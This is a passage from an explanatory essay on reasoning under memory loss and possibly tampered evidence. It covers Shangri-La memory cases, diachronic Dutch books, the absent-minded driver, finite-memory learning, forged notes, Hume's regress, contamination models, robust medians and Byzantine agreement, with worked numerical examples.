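Weatherson replies to such arguments that anyone can be put in some group of people with bad memories, so belonging to one is no reason for doubt. That is a good answer when someone has invented the group to make the argument. It is less convincing here, because the people who seem to remember choosing Vegemite are exactly those Sati cannot tell apart from herself.

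If half the travellers choose Marmite and everyone with Sati's memories makes a choice that gains 10 when the memory is genuine and loses 100 when it is false, they lose about 27 each on average. For someone who has to act, that loss matters more than who counts as rational. Weatherson's theory allows for this to some extent, because it concerns which beliefs are rational, and he says that a wise person might sometimes have beliefs that do not track their evidence.

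### Rules for when a certainty is gone

Philosophers who think that Hugh should fall to 1/2 need a rule that produces this number. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, examines a family of rules that philosophers have discussed since the 1950s. They use an ur-prior, which is roughly a set of credences showing how strongly any possible body of evidence would support any claim. The agent's credence in A at any time is then

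ur-prior of A, given all the evidence the agent has at that time.

The rule does not use yesterday's credences. On the mountain road, Hugh's evidence includes the sight of the mountains, so his credence in M is 1. In the city, his evidence is that he seems to remember the mountains and that the guardians run their scheme, so his credence in M is 1/2. If the guardians alter only some memories, it is 1/(1 + q). The rule also gives the correct credence for Talbott's diner, 0.1. Hedden proposes a similar replacement for conditionalization.

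Meacham sees another advantage of the ur-prior rule for agents that make mistakes. If an agent miscalculates its credences on Monday and conditionalizes on new evidence on Tuesday, it carries Monday's mistake forward. If it follows the ur-prior rule instead, it recalculates its credences from its current evidence, so the mistake disappears.

The rule depends on what an ur-prior is. Meacham lists several possibilities, including an agent's initial credences and its standards for weighing evidence. Whichever is right, the agent must still have its ur-prior when it applies the rule. If guardians altered Hugh's standards of evidence along with his memories, they could lead him to any conclusion they liked.

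Michael Titelbaum's rule of Limited Conditionalization, as Rescorla reports it, connects an agent's credences at any two times, consecutive or not, as long as the agent is still certain at the later time of everything it was certain of at the earlier one. The rule does not apply between the mountain road and the city, because Hugh lost a certainty in between. But it does apply between the foot of the road and the city, because at the foot of the road he was certain only of the guardians' arrangement, and he still is. His credence then that he would go through the mountains, given that he would later seem to remember them, was 1/2. Now that he does seem to remember them, his credence that he went through them should be 1/2.

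An agent can use this method when it suspects that someone tampered with its records during a particular period. It returns to what it believed before that period and updates on the evidence it has now, counting each suspect memory only as something it seems to remember. Titelbaum has a more general rule for cases where no earlier set of certainties has survived intact. Hedden accepts that Titelbaum's approach may also give the right results, but thinks a rule about present evidence is simpler.

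### Staying certain of the mountains

Wolfgang Schwarz thinks Hugh may stay certain that he went by the mountains. In *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, he accepts that Hugh's present evidence is neutral between the two routes, but denies that Hugh has to follow his present evidence alone. On the road Hugh had excellent evidence that he was going by the mountains, and he has learned nothing relevant since. Schwarz thinks people should not radically change their minds without relevant new evidence. He claims only that staying confident is not irrational.

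He supports this with two robots that collect tennis balls and put them into baskets. Each keeps a register of where the balls and baskets are. The Conservative robot keeps an entry until it detects evidence against it, while the Cartesian robot constantly rewrites the whole register from what its sensors are detecting. The Cartesian robot loses a basket's position when it turns away to pick up a ball, so the Conservative robot does the job much better.

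A reader asked Schwarz why the register does not count as present evidence, which seems a good objection. If it does count, the Conservative robot is also following its present evidence, and the example gives no reason to rely on past evidence that has left no trace. The robots also have no reason to suspect that anyone edits their registers, whereas Hugh knows who edits memories and when.

In *What if I went by the Sea?*, Schwarz considers travellers who take the other road, by the sea. If the guardians change only a sea traveller's mental images and leave his belief intact, he should ignore the images and remain sure that he came by sea. But if they also implant the belief that he came through the mountains, a traveller who follows Schwarz's advice will keep that false belief.

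Schwarz accepts that this can be expensive. Suppose the coin lands tails nine times out of ten and the guardians implant the belief in every sea traveller. Of 1,000 travellers, all will be sure that they came through the mountains, and about 900 will be wrong. If each bets $1 on it at even odds, together they lose about $800. Travellers who go by their present evidence would decline the bet, because their credence that they came through the mountains is only 0.1.

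He suggests that a traveller could stay certain that he came through the mountains and still refuse to bet much on it, because he would make the same bet if he had come by sea. That would save the money, but his certainty would no longer guide his actions. An agent deciding whether to start a pump would still need a number to use in place of its certainty, and 1/(1 + q) is the obvious candidate.

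David Chalmers suggested a variant to Schwarz in which the guardians toss a second coin for each traveller who arrives. If it lands tails, they replace his memories and beliefs with those of the other road. Suppose each coin lands tails nine times out of ten. The chance that a traveller comes by sea but remembers the mountains is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the chance that he comes through the mountains and remembers them is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. So 81 of every 82 travellers who remember the mountains came by sea. Schwarz still thinks a mountain traveller with intact memories should stay certain that he came through the mountains, and should conclude that the second coin landed heads.

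If the second coin always lands tails, even Schwarz thinks a traveller who remains confident of the setup should give up the implanted belief, because a memory of the mountains would then show that he came by sea. A record that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, so long as the agent knows to reverse it.

### Betting against someone who will lose a certainty

Hugh can predict that he will lose his certainty, which might let someone exploit him. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look acceptable to an agent but together guarantee a loss. Philosophers have used Dutch books to argue that violating conditionalization is irrational.

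In Hedden's example, an agent has a credence of 0.5 in E and a credence of 0.75 in H given E, but if it learns E, it will set its credence in H to 0.65. A bookmaker offers it two bets now and a third if E turns out to be true. Each bet is exactly fair by the credences the agent has when it makes that bet.

| Outcome | Bets made now | Bet made after learning E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and H | +$30 | −$35 | −$5 |
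| E but not H | −$70 | +$65 | −$5 |
| Not E | −$5 | none | −$5 |

The bookmaker can add a cent to each offer so that the agent prefers accepting to declining, and the agent still loses almost $5 whatever happens.

A bookmaker could try something similar with Hugh. On the mountain road, he sells Hugh a ticket for $99 that pays $100 if Hugh came through the mountains. In the city, Hugh thinks the ticket is worth $50, so he is happy to sell it back for $51, which leaves him $48 down. If Hugh had gone by sea, the bookmaker could have done the same with a ticket that pays if Hugh came by sea, so Hugh seems bound to lose whichever way the coin falls.

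But the scheme works only if the bookmaker remembers which road they took and Hugh doesn't work it out from the offer. If Hugh knows how the bookmaker operates, an offer to buy a ticket that pays out on the mountains is evidence that he came that way, and he should refuse to sell it. A bookmaker who had to make every traveller in the city the same offer could not guarantee a profit, because any bet that is fair at a credence of 1/2 and loses money for mountain travellers makes money for sea travellers. Like anyone, Hugh is vulnerable to someone who knows more than he does. While still on the road, he could also protect himself by making a binding agreement not to sell the ticket, which would leave him $49 better off.

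There is a more general reason to be careful with these arguments. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (Rescorla, 2016), van Fraassen showed that people who break the reflection principle are open to a Dutch book in the same way. Since the principle gives bad advice on the mountain road, some philosophers have concluded that all arguments from bets made at different times must be flawed.

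Christensen draws this conclusion because he thinks a person's beliefs at different times do not have to agree, any more than two people's beliefs do. Hedden compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best from their own point of view and both end up worse off. Each of the agent's selves accepts a bet that looks good by its own credences, and together they lose money, but neither has been irrational. Briggs objects that nobody could plan or reason over time if their earlier and later selves agreed no more than strangers do.

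Briggs's own solution distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation is incoherent, because the two beliefs cannot both be true. Someone who only suspects that they hold two such beliefs is not incoherent, since the suspicion may be correct. To tell which fault a Dutch book reveals, Briggs keeps the bets fixed and checks how they would turn out in every possible situation, including those in which the agent has different beliefs and would not have accepted them. The agent is incoherent if the bets lose money in every situation, and self-doubting if they lose money only in situations where the agent's beliefs would lead it to accept them.

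By this test, breaking conditionalization is incoherent, whereas breaking the reflection principle shows only that the agent expects to stop conditionalizing. Briggs thinks this expectation is sometimes entirely reasonable, and gives the threat of undetectable memory-wiping in Shangri-La as an example. So Hugh does nothing wrong on the mountain road when he is certain of what he sees but expects to doubt it later.

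Briggs treats the drop in Hugh's credence to 1/2 on arrival as a failure to conditionalize, one he was right to expect, while under Rescorla's formulation he has broken no rule. Both can still agree that he should now turn down bets about his route from anyone who saw him on the road.

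## Choosing a policy when memory is missing

Hugh reached Shangri-La with a memory that might have been false. Other agents know that they will forget something they need, and they can decide in advance what to do when that happens. Game theorists say an agent has imperfect recall when it loses information it once had. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) devised the best-known example, about a driver who cannot tell whether he has already passed an exit.

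### The absent-minded driver

A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home. The motorway has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this in the bar, and he has no way to keep track of the exits he passes.

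He can't plan to pass the first exit and leave at the second, because he won't know which is which. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he never exits he gets 1. He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. Suppose he continues with probability p at each exit. He then gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so his expected result is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

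The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, for an expected result of 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would give 1.25.

Choosing at random helps the driver because he may face the same situation twice on one journey, which Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness. Following a 1957 result of Isbell's, they prove that an agent who never faces the same situation twice can always do as well without choosing at random.

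### Reconsidering at the exit

The driver sets off and reaches an exit. He was certain he would, so he has learned nothing new. Under his plan, every journey reaches the first exit and two-thirds of journeys go on to the second. Three of every five arrivals at an exit are therefore at the first, so his credence that this is the first should be 0.6.

He now asks whether 2/3 is still the best probability. If this is the first exit, continuing with probability p from here on is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If it is the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Writing α for his credence that this is the first exit, he calculates

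W(p) = α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = (7α − 3)/(6α) when α is at least 3/7. With α at 0.6, this gives 1/3. Changing from 2/3 to 1/3 seems to raise his expected result from 1.6 to 1.8, so he wants to abandon the plan he made in the bar, although neither his information nor his aims have changed.

If he reasoned like this at every exit, he would average only V(1/3), which is 1. This is partly because the credence of 0.6 is correct only for a driver who continues with probability 2/3. For one who continues with probability 1/3, it should be 0.75, and the formula then gives 1/2. Repeating the correction eventually brings him to 4/9, where his credence is consistent with his choice and he no longer wants to change, but this is still worse than the original plan.

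| Chance of continuing at each exit | How he might arrive at it | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best plan without using chance | 1 |
| 2/3 | Best plan made in the bar | 1.33 |
| 1/3 | First revision at the exit | 1 |
| 4/9 | Revision that he no longer wants to revise | 1.19 |

### Controlling only the present choice

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that a driver can decide only what to do at the exit where he is, and that the calculation of W(p) is wrong because it assumes he can change his choices at both exits at once.

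Suppose, then, that he takes it as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. His options are worth

exit now: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

continue now: 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

He is indifferent, so he has nothing to gain by departing from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan has this property in any problem of this kind.

It may still seem odd that the driver values his journey at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 when he reaches an exit he was sure to reach. A companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997), explains such shifts using a passenger in a car that exits at each of two intersections with probability 1/2. The passenger can't tell the intersections apart. At the start, the chance of reaching the end of the road is 1/4. At an intersection, the passenger's credence in being at the first is 2/3, so the chance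 becomes 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

Suppose a ticket paying $100 at the end of the road costs $30. Buying one at the start loses $5 on average, but a passenger who buys one at every intersection gains $5 per journey on average. This is because a ticket loses money on average at the first intersection but makes money on average at the second, and a passenger at the start knows they are not yet at the second. The two credences are answers to different questions, so neither needs to be revised.

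### What remains disputed

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to Aumann and others, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) question why the driver should assume that changing his mind once tells him nothing about what he does in identical circumstances. If he instead expects to make the same change at the other exit, the only choice he will not want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9. They think both assumptions have some appeal and neither is always right.

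In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa proposes removing the problem by describing the driver as two separate agents, one for each exit. Piccione and Rubinstein object that two agents could settle on one always exiting and the other always continuing. If each agent is equally likely to come first, the expected payoff is 2, which a single forgetful driver cannot achieve.

The reply also depends on the credence of 0.6. The driver could instead assign credences by dividing the probability of each complete journey equally among the exits it reaches. One-third of journeys end at the first exit and two-thirds reach both, so his credence that he is at the first is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. If his choice at the other exit is held fixed, continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he no longer has reason to follow the plan.

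Piccione and Rubinstein show that this rule can cost the driver money. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a road has one intersection or two, and the driver always continues. Under the rule, his credence that he is on the one-intersection road is 1/2, so he will accept a bet that wins $1.10 on that road and loses $1 on the other. But if someone offers the bet at every intersection, he takes it twice on the longer road and loses $2, for an average loss of 45 cents a journey. Piccione and Rubinstein still have no firm view about which rule is right.

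Aumann's reply does not help a driver who cannot randomise. His best plan is never to exit, so when he reaches an intersection, it is equally likely to be either one. If he assumes he will continue at the other intersection, exiting is worth 2 on average and continuing only 1, so he wants to break the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein consider this the purest form of the paradox, because an agent may not have a coin to toss.

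A plan can also pass the test without being the best one. Suppose the engineer has to set two valves an hour apart and will forget how she set the first. Opening both is worth 10, closing both is worth 6, and setting them differently is worth 0. If she plans to close both, changing only the valve in front of her would reduce the value from 6 to 0, so the plan passes the test. She has to compare whole plans to see that opening both is better.

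Piccione and Rubinstein nevertheless accept that an agent who can commit to the best plan should do so. The disagreement is about how someone who stops at an exit and reconsiders could justify following that plan.

### Deciding once

In a blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asks why the driver should not just remember or recompute the plan at each exit and carry it out. An agent using updateless decision theory does this. It chooses the best policy at the start, covering all the situations it can tell apart, and then follows it. The driver needs no credence about which exit he is at, because V(p) already includes the effects of his rule at both exits. Dai admits that a theory that does not use this credence is not a very satisfying account of what the driver should believe.

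Dai's advice seems right for deciding how to act. The driver can't make a choice for one exit alone, because he will accept the same reasoning at both. So he should judge the reasoning by its results over the whole journey, where he gets 1.33 by following the plan and 1 by revising it. An agent that can't tell its situations apart may do better by keeping a policy it chose earlier than by working out the best action each time.

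The agent can still use new information. If a sign at the second exit reads "last exit", the driver can tell the exits apart, and a good policy would have him leave when he sees it. But he should not change the policy merely because the time to apply it has arrived.

Finding the best policy can be hard, though. The driver only had to find the peak of a simple curve, but *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows that such problems are in general equivalent to finding the highest value of a polynomial, an expression like 4p − 3p² that may have many variables. Because this is hard, *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) turns to plans that the agent cannot improve by changing its action in one situation. These are easier to find, but they include plans like closing both valves.

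### Learning with a few memory states

An agent may also know that it can retain only a little of what it observes. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out how well such an agent can decide which of two hypotheses is true from an endless series of independent observations. The agent's memory has only m possible states. After each observation, it moves to a new state by a fixed rule that uses only the old state and the latest observation.

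Suppose that each observation has two possible results, and that the first result has probability p under one hypothesis and a smaller probability q under the other. If the hypotheses are equally likely at the start, the lowest long-run error rate that any such rule can approach is

1 / (1 + γ^((m − 1)/2)), where γ = p(1 − q) / [q(1 − p)],

as Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*, restate the result. For example, a warning lamp might show green 60% of the time if a pump is sound and 40% of the time if it is faulty. Then γ is 2.25, which gives these limits.

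| Memory states | Lowest long-run error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 2.5% |

An agent with unlimited memory could count the green readings and make its error as small as it liked, but an agent with only two memory states is no more accurate with endless readings than with one.

To get close to these limits, an agent must rarely leave its most confident states. Suppose an agent has three states, "sound", "unsure" and "faulty". It moves one step towards "sound" on a green reading and one step towards "faulty" on a red one, and it guesses when unsure. If it responds to every reading, it is wrong about 37% of the time. If it ignores 99 in 100 of the readings that would move it out of "sound" or "faulty", its error falls to about 31%, because it then spends hardly any time in "unsure", where it has to guess.

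Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, studies an agent that must act once its observations stop, which has a fixed chance of happening after each one. The best rule for this agent can also ignore most of the evidence that arrives when its memory is near an extreme state. The published version, Wilson (2014), derives the best rule by treating each memory state in each period as a separate player, as Gilboa divided the driver into two. The rule reproduces several biases, including confirmation bias and the tendency of people with opposed beliefs to move further apart. An agent that seems stubborn may therefore be making good use of a small memory. But these models assume that the truth stays the same. If the pump can break down next month, an agent that ignores nearly every red reading will go on believing an outdated memory.

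Deciding by chance which readings to ignore can save a lot of memory, just as chance helped the driver. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) shows that for any memory size there are problems in which every rule without randomness does little better than guessing, while a randomised rule with only two states is almost always right. *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) proves that, for any one problem, a rule without randomness can beat the best randomised rule if it has a fixed number of extra bits, and that this number doesn't grow with the size of the memory. An agent with plenty of storage therefore loses little by not randomising.

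### Notes to a later self

The driver's difficulty disappears if he can leave himself a note. Suppose his dashboard has a light that stays on once switched on, and he switches it on as he passes the first exit. At each exit, he continues if the light is off and exits if it is on, so he gets home every time. This single reliable yes-or-no record raises his expected result from 4/3 to 4.

Other notes contain an instruction but not the reasons for it. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an officer who can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still tell them whether to fire. Similarly, someone may be unable to memorise a detailed report but able to remember the decision they based on it.

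Suppose the engineer reads a long inspection report in the morning and leaves herself a note saying "leave the pump off", but by the afternoon she has forgotten the report. From what she still remembers, she would be 95% confident that the pump is sound, and starting it would have an expected value of 4.5. If the note is certainly hers, she should still follow it without trying to reconstruct her reasons. In the morning she wanted the same things and knew everything relevant that she knows now, so deciding again with less information could only make the decision worse.

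Following the note blindly is no longer best once she knows something she did not consider when she wrote it. If the basement has started to flood, leaving the pump off may be the more dangerous choice. A note that read "leave the pump off unless the basement floods" would have covered this, because it records a policy and not just an action.

### When someone may have forged the note

*Strategic Learning with Asymmetric Rationality* (2025) models a well-informed sender and a receiver with limited memory. It assumes that the sender can choose whether to produce evidence but cannot fabricate it. That assumption doesn't hold for a note on a dashboard, which someone could forge.

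Suppose that, with probability f, a prankster switches on the driver's light before he leaves the bar. A driver who obeys the light blindly then takes the first exit whenever the prankster has interfered, so his expected result is 4(1 − f). This beats ignoring the light as long as f is below 2/3. But he can also treat the light as partial evidence, by always continuing when it is off and continuing with probability p when it is on. His expected result is then

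f(4p − 3p²) + (1 − f)(4 − 3p).

This is W(p) with f in place of α. The formula gives the right answer here because the prankster has fixed f before the driver chooses anything. It gave the wrong answer at the exit because α depended on the driver's own choices.

| Chance of forgery | Obey the light blindly | Ignore the light | Best chance of continuing when it is on | Result of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
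| 0 | 4 | 1.33 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 1.33 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.33 | 0.54 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Blind obedience remains the best policy until the chance of forgery reaches 3/7, or about 43%.

A prankster who knows the driver's policy is more dangerous, because f may then depend on that policy. If the driver is known to always obey the light, the prankster has a reason to interfere every time, which would leave the driver with 0. If the driver instead continues with probability 2/3 when the light is on, he can expect at least 4/3 whatever the prankster does. He can expect 2 if nobody interferes, which is half of what he would get by always obeying an honest light. The guarantee of at least 4/3 assumes that the prankster can switch the light on but not off.

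How suspicious someone can be of a note and still follow it also depends on the action it supports. Suppose the engineer would always have written "leave the pump off" if the report had described a fault, and never otherwise. With the values used earlier, she should obey the note unless the chance that a forger would have left one when there was no fault exceeds about 53%. For her earlier note, "pump checked", the limit is lower: she should not start the pump on the strength of it if the chance of finding it beside an unchecked pump exceeds about 22%. This is partly because starting a faulty pump is far worse than leaving a sound one off.

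She could make her notes harder to forge by adding a sign that only she knows. But she has to remember the sign, or she will reject her own notes.

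## Limiting how much weight doubt gets

The driver's best response to the light depended on f, the chance of forgery, and Hugh's credence in the mountains depended on q. Neither can know these numbers exactly. An agent that puts the chance of forgery at 5% can doubt that estimate, then doubt its judgement of how good its estimates are, and so on. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that anyone who did this consistently would end up believing nothing.

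### Hume's regress

Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise* of 1739, begins with arithmetic. The rules of addition are certain, but people make mistakes when they apply them. Someone who adds up a long column should therefore trust the total only as far as their past record with sums allows. Hume then extends the point to every judgement:

1. A person judges how probable a claim is.
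2. They correct this by judging how reliable their own judgement is.
3. The correction could be mistaken too, so they have to judge that as well. Even a favourable verdict is only probable, so it weakens the original belief a little more.
4. The same applies to every further verdict, and "No finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated in infinitum".

The regress is supposed to end in suspended judgement rather than confident disbelief. Millican (2018) explains in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* that Hume measures support on a scale where 0 means indifference and −1 means certain falsehood. On this scale, a method that was right 95 times and wrong 5 times scores (95 − 5)/100, or 0.9.

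Hume could find no error in the argument, but he said that nobody had ever sincerely and constantly accepted its conclusion. He thought that nature makes people judge as it makes them breathe, and that after the second correction the reasoning becomes so strained that it stops affecting what they believe. This explains why people stop correcting their judgments, but it doesn't give an agent that never tires of the exercise a reason to stop.

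The mathematical reply is that a quantity can decrease forever without reaching zero. Suppose the engineer starts certain of a total, then subtracts 0.1 from her confidence for her first doubt, 0.05 for her second, 0.025 for her third, and so on. The doubts add up to 0.2, so her confidence never falls below 0.8. If each doubt instead removes that fraction of her remaining confidence, she ends up at about 0.81. But her confidence only levels off like this if the doubts shrink fast enough. If each doubt removes a tenth of what is left, her confidence falls below 0.1 after 22 doubts and keeps falling towards zero.

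We can expect each further correction for doubt to be smaller than the last, because a flawed judgement can still be right by luck. Suppose the engineer's total has a 0.95 chance of being right if her assessment of her own reliability is sound, and a 0.5 chance if it isn't. Suppose too that each assessment has the same chances of being sound, depending on whether the one above it is sound. With one level of doubt, her credence in the total is 0.95. With two it is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.9275, with three it is about 0.917, and it settles at about 0.909. Each correction is 0.45 times the one before. Repeatedly multiplying 0.95 by itself would take her credence towards zero, but that assumes a total must be wrong whenever the assessment behind it is unsound.

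Millican's main objection is that reason does not require anyone to keep assessing their own assessments. He imagines solving a quadratic equation when a mistake would cost him $1,000. If he has solved 95% of such equations correctly, he should pay up to $50 to insure against a mistake, so assessing his own reliability is worthwhile. To gain anything by assessing that assessment, he would need new information, such as how accurate his earlier estimates of his reliability had been. Even then, he would probably change only how much he paid for the insurance, not his answer. Millican finds it very hard to think of a realistic case that calls for a further level of assessment.

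The same test applies to the engineer's 5%. If the plant's files show that she usually puts the risk of forgery at half its true level, she should double her estimate. If she knows only that she might be wrong, the true figure could as easily be lower as higher. Thomas Reid had already objected that further reflection need not lower a probability. Hume left the argument out of his *Enquiry* of 1748, and Millican suspects that Hume had tried it on examples and seen it fail.

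### A fixed share for the unknown

An agent can stop the regress and still suspect that its whole picture of the situation is wrong. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a way to represent such a suspicion with one number. He was thinking of measurements that mostly follow the familiar bell curve, except that gross errors affect a small fraction of them. In his contamination model, the true distribution of the data is

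Q = (1 − ε) × P + ε × R.

P is the distribution that the agent's model predicts, ε is a number between 0 and 1, and R can be any distribution. The inputs behave as modelled with weight 1 − ε, and may be anything, including whatever a forger chooses, with weight ε. The agent has to decide how much weight to give to the possibility that its records fail, but it doesn't have to describe the ways in which they might.

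Since R could be anything, an act has no single expected value in the model. The cancellation argument avoided this by assuming that all acts do equally well if the records are false. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a rule for agents that cannot assume this. The agent calculates each act's expected value under every probability distribution in a set, then chooses the act whose lowest expected value is highest.

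Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. The most distinctive is uncertainty aversion, the assumption that an agent who is indifferent between two acts never considers a mixture of them worse. Suppose someone doesn't know the proportion of red to black balls in an urn and is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. If they toss a fair coin to pick the colour, their chance of winning is exactly one half whatever the urn contains, which many people find reassuring.

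Applied to the contamination model, the worst-case rule puts all the unknown weight on each act's worst outcome:

V(a) = (1 − ε) × U(a) + ε × w(a).

Here U(a) is the act's expected value if the model is right, and w(a) is the value of its worst outcome. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination*, give conditions on preferences that lead to exactly this formula. They describe a person who is nearly convinced of one set of probabilities but fears, with weight ε, that the conviction is completely wrong. *Worst-case expected utility* derives a similar rule by having the agent add one unforeseen event to its list of possibilities and assume that each act would have its worst result if that event occurred.

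Suppose the engineer's readings suggest that she can restart a cooling line. Restarting is worth 10 if her model is right and −40 at worst, while leaving the line off is worth 2 whatever happens. Restarting is then worth 10 − 50ε.

| Weight on the unknown (ε) | Restart | Leave off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 7.5 | 2 |
| 0.16 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −15 | 2 |
| 1 | −40 | 2 |

She should restart the line if ε is below 0.16 and leave it off if ε is higher. This is bounded doubt, meaning doubt that can change a choice without deciding every choice. If the loss from restarting could be no more than 5, for example, restarting would be better for any ε up to about 0.53.

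As ε approaches 1, U(a) drops out of the formula and the agent picks the act with the least bad worst outcome, whatever its readings are. In formal terms this is paralysis, though the agent may still be acting. For example, if leaving the line off could lead to an explosion worth −60, an agent with ε close to 1 would restart it every time, even if all the gauges indicated that it should stay off.

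A small ε does not by itself limit how much weight doubt gets, because the agent multiplies ε by the size of the worst outcome. If restarting could cause a loss of a million, the engineer should leave the line off once ε exceeds about eight in a million. If there were no limit to how bad the worst outcome could be, any ε above zero would rule out restarting. An agent that follows this rule therefore needs a limit on the losses it considers, which raises the same problems as the tiny credences and enormous stakes discussed earlier.

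### When looking increases doubt

Agents that use sets of probabilities can also become less certain by learning the result of an event, whichever result it is. Statisticians call this dilation. *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities* (Caprio and Seidenfeld, 2023) illustrates it with two flips of a fair coin that may be linked in some unknown way. Before the first flip, the probability that the second lands heads is exactly one half. If the first lands heads, that probability could be anything from 0, if the flips always differ, to 1, if they always match. The range is just as wide if the first lands tails.

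The contamination model has the same problem. If the agent sees evidence E and updates every distribution in its set, the weight on the unknown becomes

ε / [ε + (1 − ε) × P(E)].

This is larger than ε unless the model gave E probability 1. The unknown part includes hypotheses under which E was certain to happen, just as whatever the agent experiences is certain under the hypothesis of Descartes' deceiver.

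Suppose ε is 0.05 and the engineer notices two details unrelated to the cooling line, such as the colour of the ink on a label and whether the clock shows an odd or even minute. If each detail had a probability of one half under her model, P(E) is 0.25 and her ε rises to about 0.17. Restarting is now worth only 1.3, so she leaves the line off, as she would have if the ink had been another colour.

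She can avoid this by choosing a policy before she looks. Restarting the line regardless of the ink and the clock is worth 7.5 at the start, compared with 2 for leaving it off. If she follows that policy, the details do no harm. The absent-minded driver also did better by keeping to his plan, although his problem was not remembering where he was.

### Combining several readings

So far, the engineer has limited the weight she gives to doubt about everything at once. When she has several readings of the same quantity, she can also limit how far any one of them can mislead her by using the median instead of the mean. Suppose five gauges show a water temperature of 20, 21, 21, 22 and 900 degrees. The mean is 196.8, which is far from every reading. The median, the middle value when the readings are sorted, is 21. If the faulty gauge showed 9,000 instead, the mean would rise to 1,816.8 and the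 median would still be 21.

Statisticians compare methods like these by their breakdown point, the largest share of the data that can be arbitrarily wrong without making the result arbitrarily wrong. Davies and Gather (2005) trace the idea to work by Frank Hampel in 1968 and 1971. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, gives the breakdown point of the mean as 0, since a single bad value can move it any distance. For the median of n values it is

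⌊(n − 1)/2⌋ / n,

where the brackets mean rounding down. No method does better if adding the same amount to every reading has to add that amount to the result. With five gauges, the median withstands two bad ones. A saboteur who controls two can still push it up or down a little, but only within the range of the three honest readings. If he controls three, he can make it anything he likes.

This protection makes the estimate less precise when nothing is wrong. If the errors follow a bell curve, the engineer needs about 57% more readings to get the same precision from a median as from a mean. Huber worked out a compromise. The mean is the point where the readings pull equally in both directions, if each pulls in proportion to its distance, and Huber put a cap on that pull. If no reading can pull harder than one that is 1.5 degrees away, the five gauges give about 21.4. The best cap depends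 on ε, so an agent that expects more gross errors should set it lower. Removing the cap gives the mean, and lowering it towards zero gives the median.

A median is reliable only if most of its inputs are. Agreement among gauges is weak evidence when the same fault could have affected them all, and the median of five gauges is worthless if one power failure froze three of them. The outlier can also be right. If four gauges have been stuck since the morning and the fifth has correctly detected steam at 900 degrees, an engineer who relies on the median will discard the only warning she has.

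### When a liar tells different people different things

The engineer could take a median because she saw all five readings herself. People who have to act together often learn what others know only through messages, and a liar can then send different messages to different people. In 1982 the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described this as the problem of Byzantine generals, some of whom may be traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger. They showed that if participants cannot sign their messages, agreement despite f liars needs at least

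3f + 1

participants in total. One liar therefore requires four participants, two require seven and three require ten.

Three people cannot guarantee that the honest ones will agree if one of the three may be lying. Suppose a manager orders an engineer and a technician either to open a valve or to close it. The honest participants must all act on the same order, and if the manager is honest, it must be the order he gave. The engineer hears "open" from the manager, but the technician tells her that the manager said "close". If the technician is lying, the engineer must open the valve. If the manager instead gave them different orders, she would have heard the same things, so she cannot tell the two cases apart and has to open it in both. By the same reasoning, an honest technician who heard "close" from the manager has to close it. A lying manager can therefore make the engineer try to open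 the valve while the technician tries to close it.

Adding a second technician solves the problem. The three recipients tell one another what they heard, and each follows the majority. If the manager is honest and one technician lies, the engineer still has two correct reports out of three. If the manager is the liar, the other three are honest, so they all have the same list of orders and reach the same decision.

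A median needs 2f + 1 readings to withstand f bad ones. When participants can't see everything first-hand, f more participants are necessary. Unforgeable signatures remove the need for these extra participants. The technician could then no longer misquote the manager, and three participants would be enough to cope with one liar.

### When the corrupted input is the measure of success

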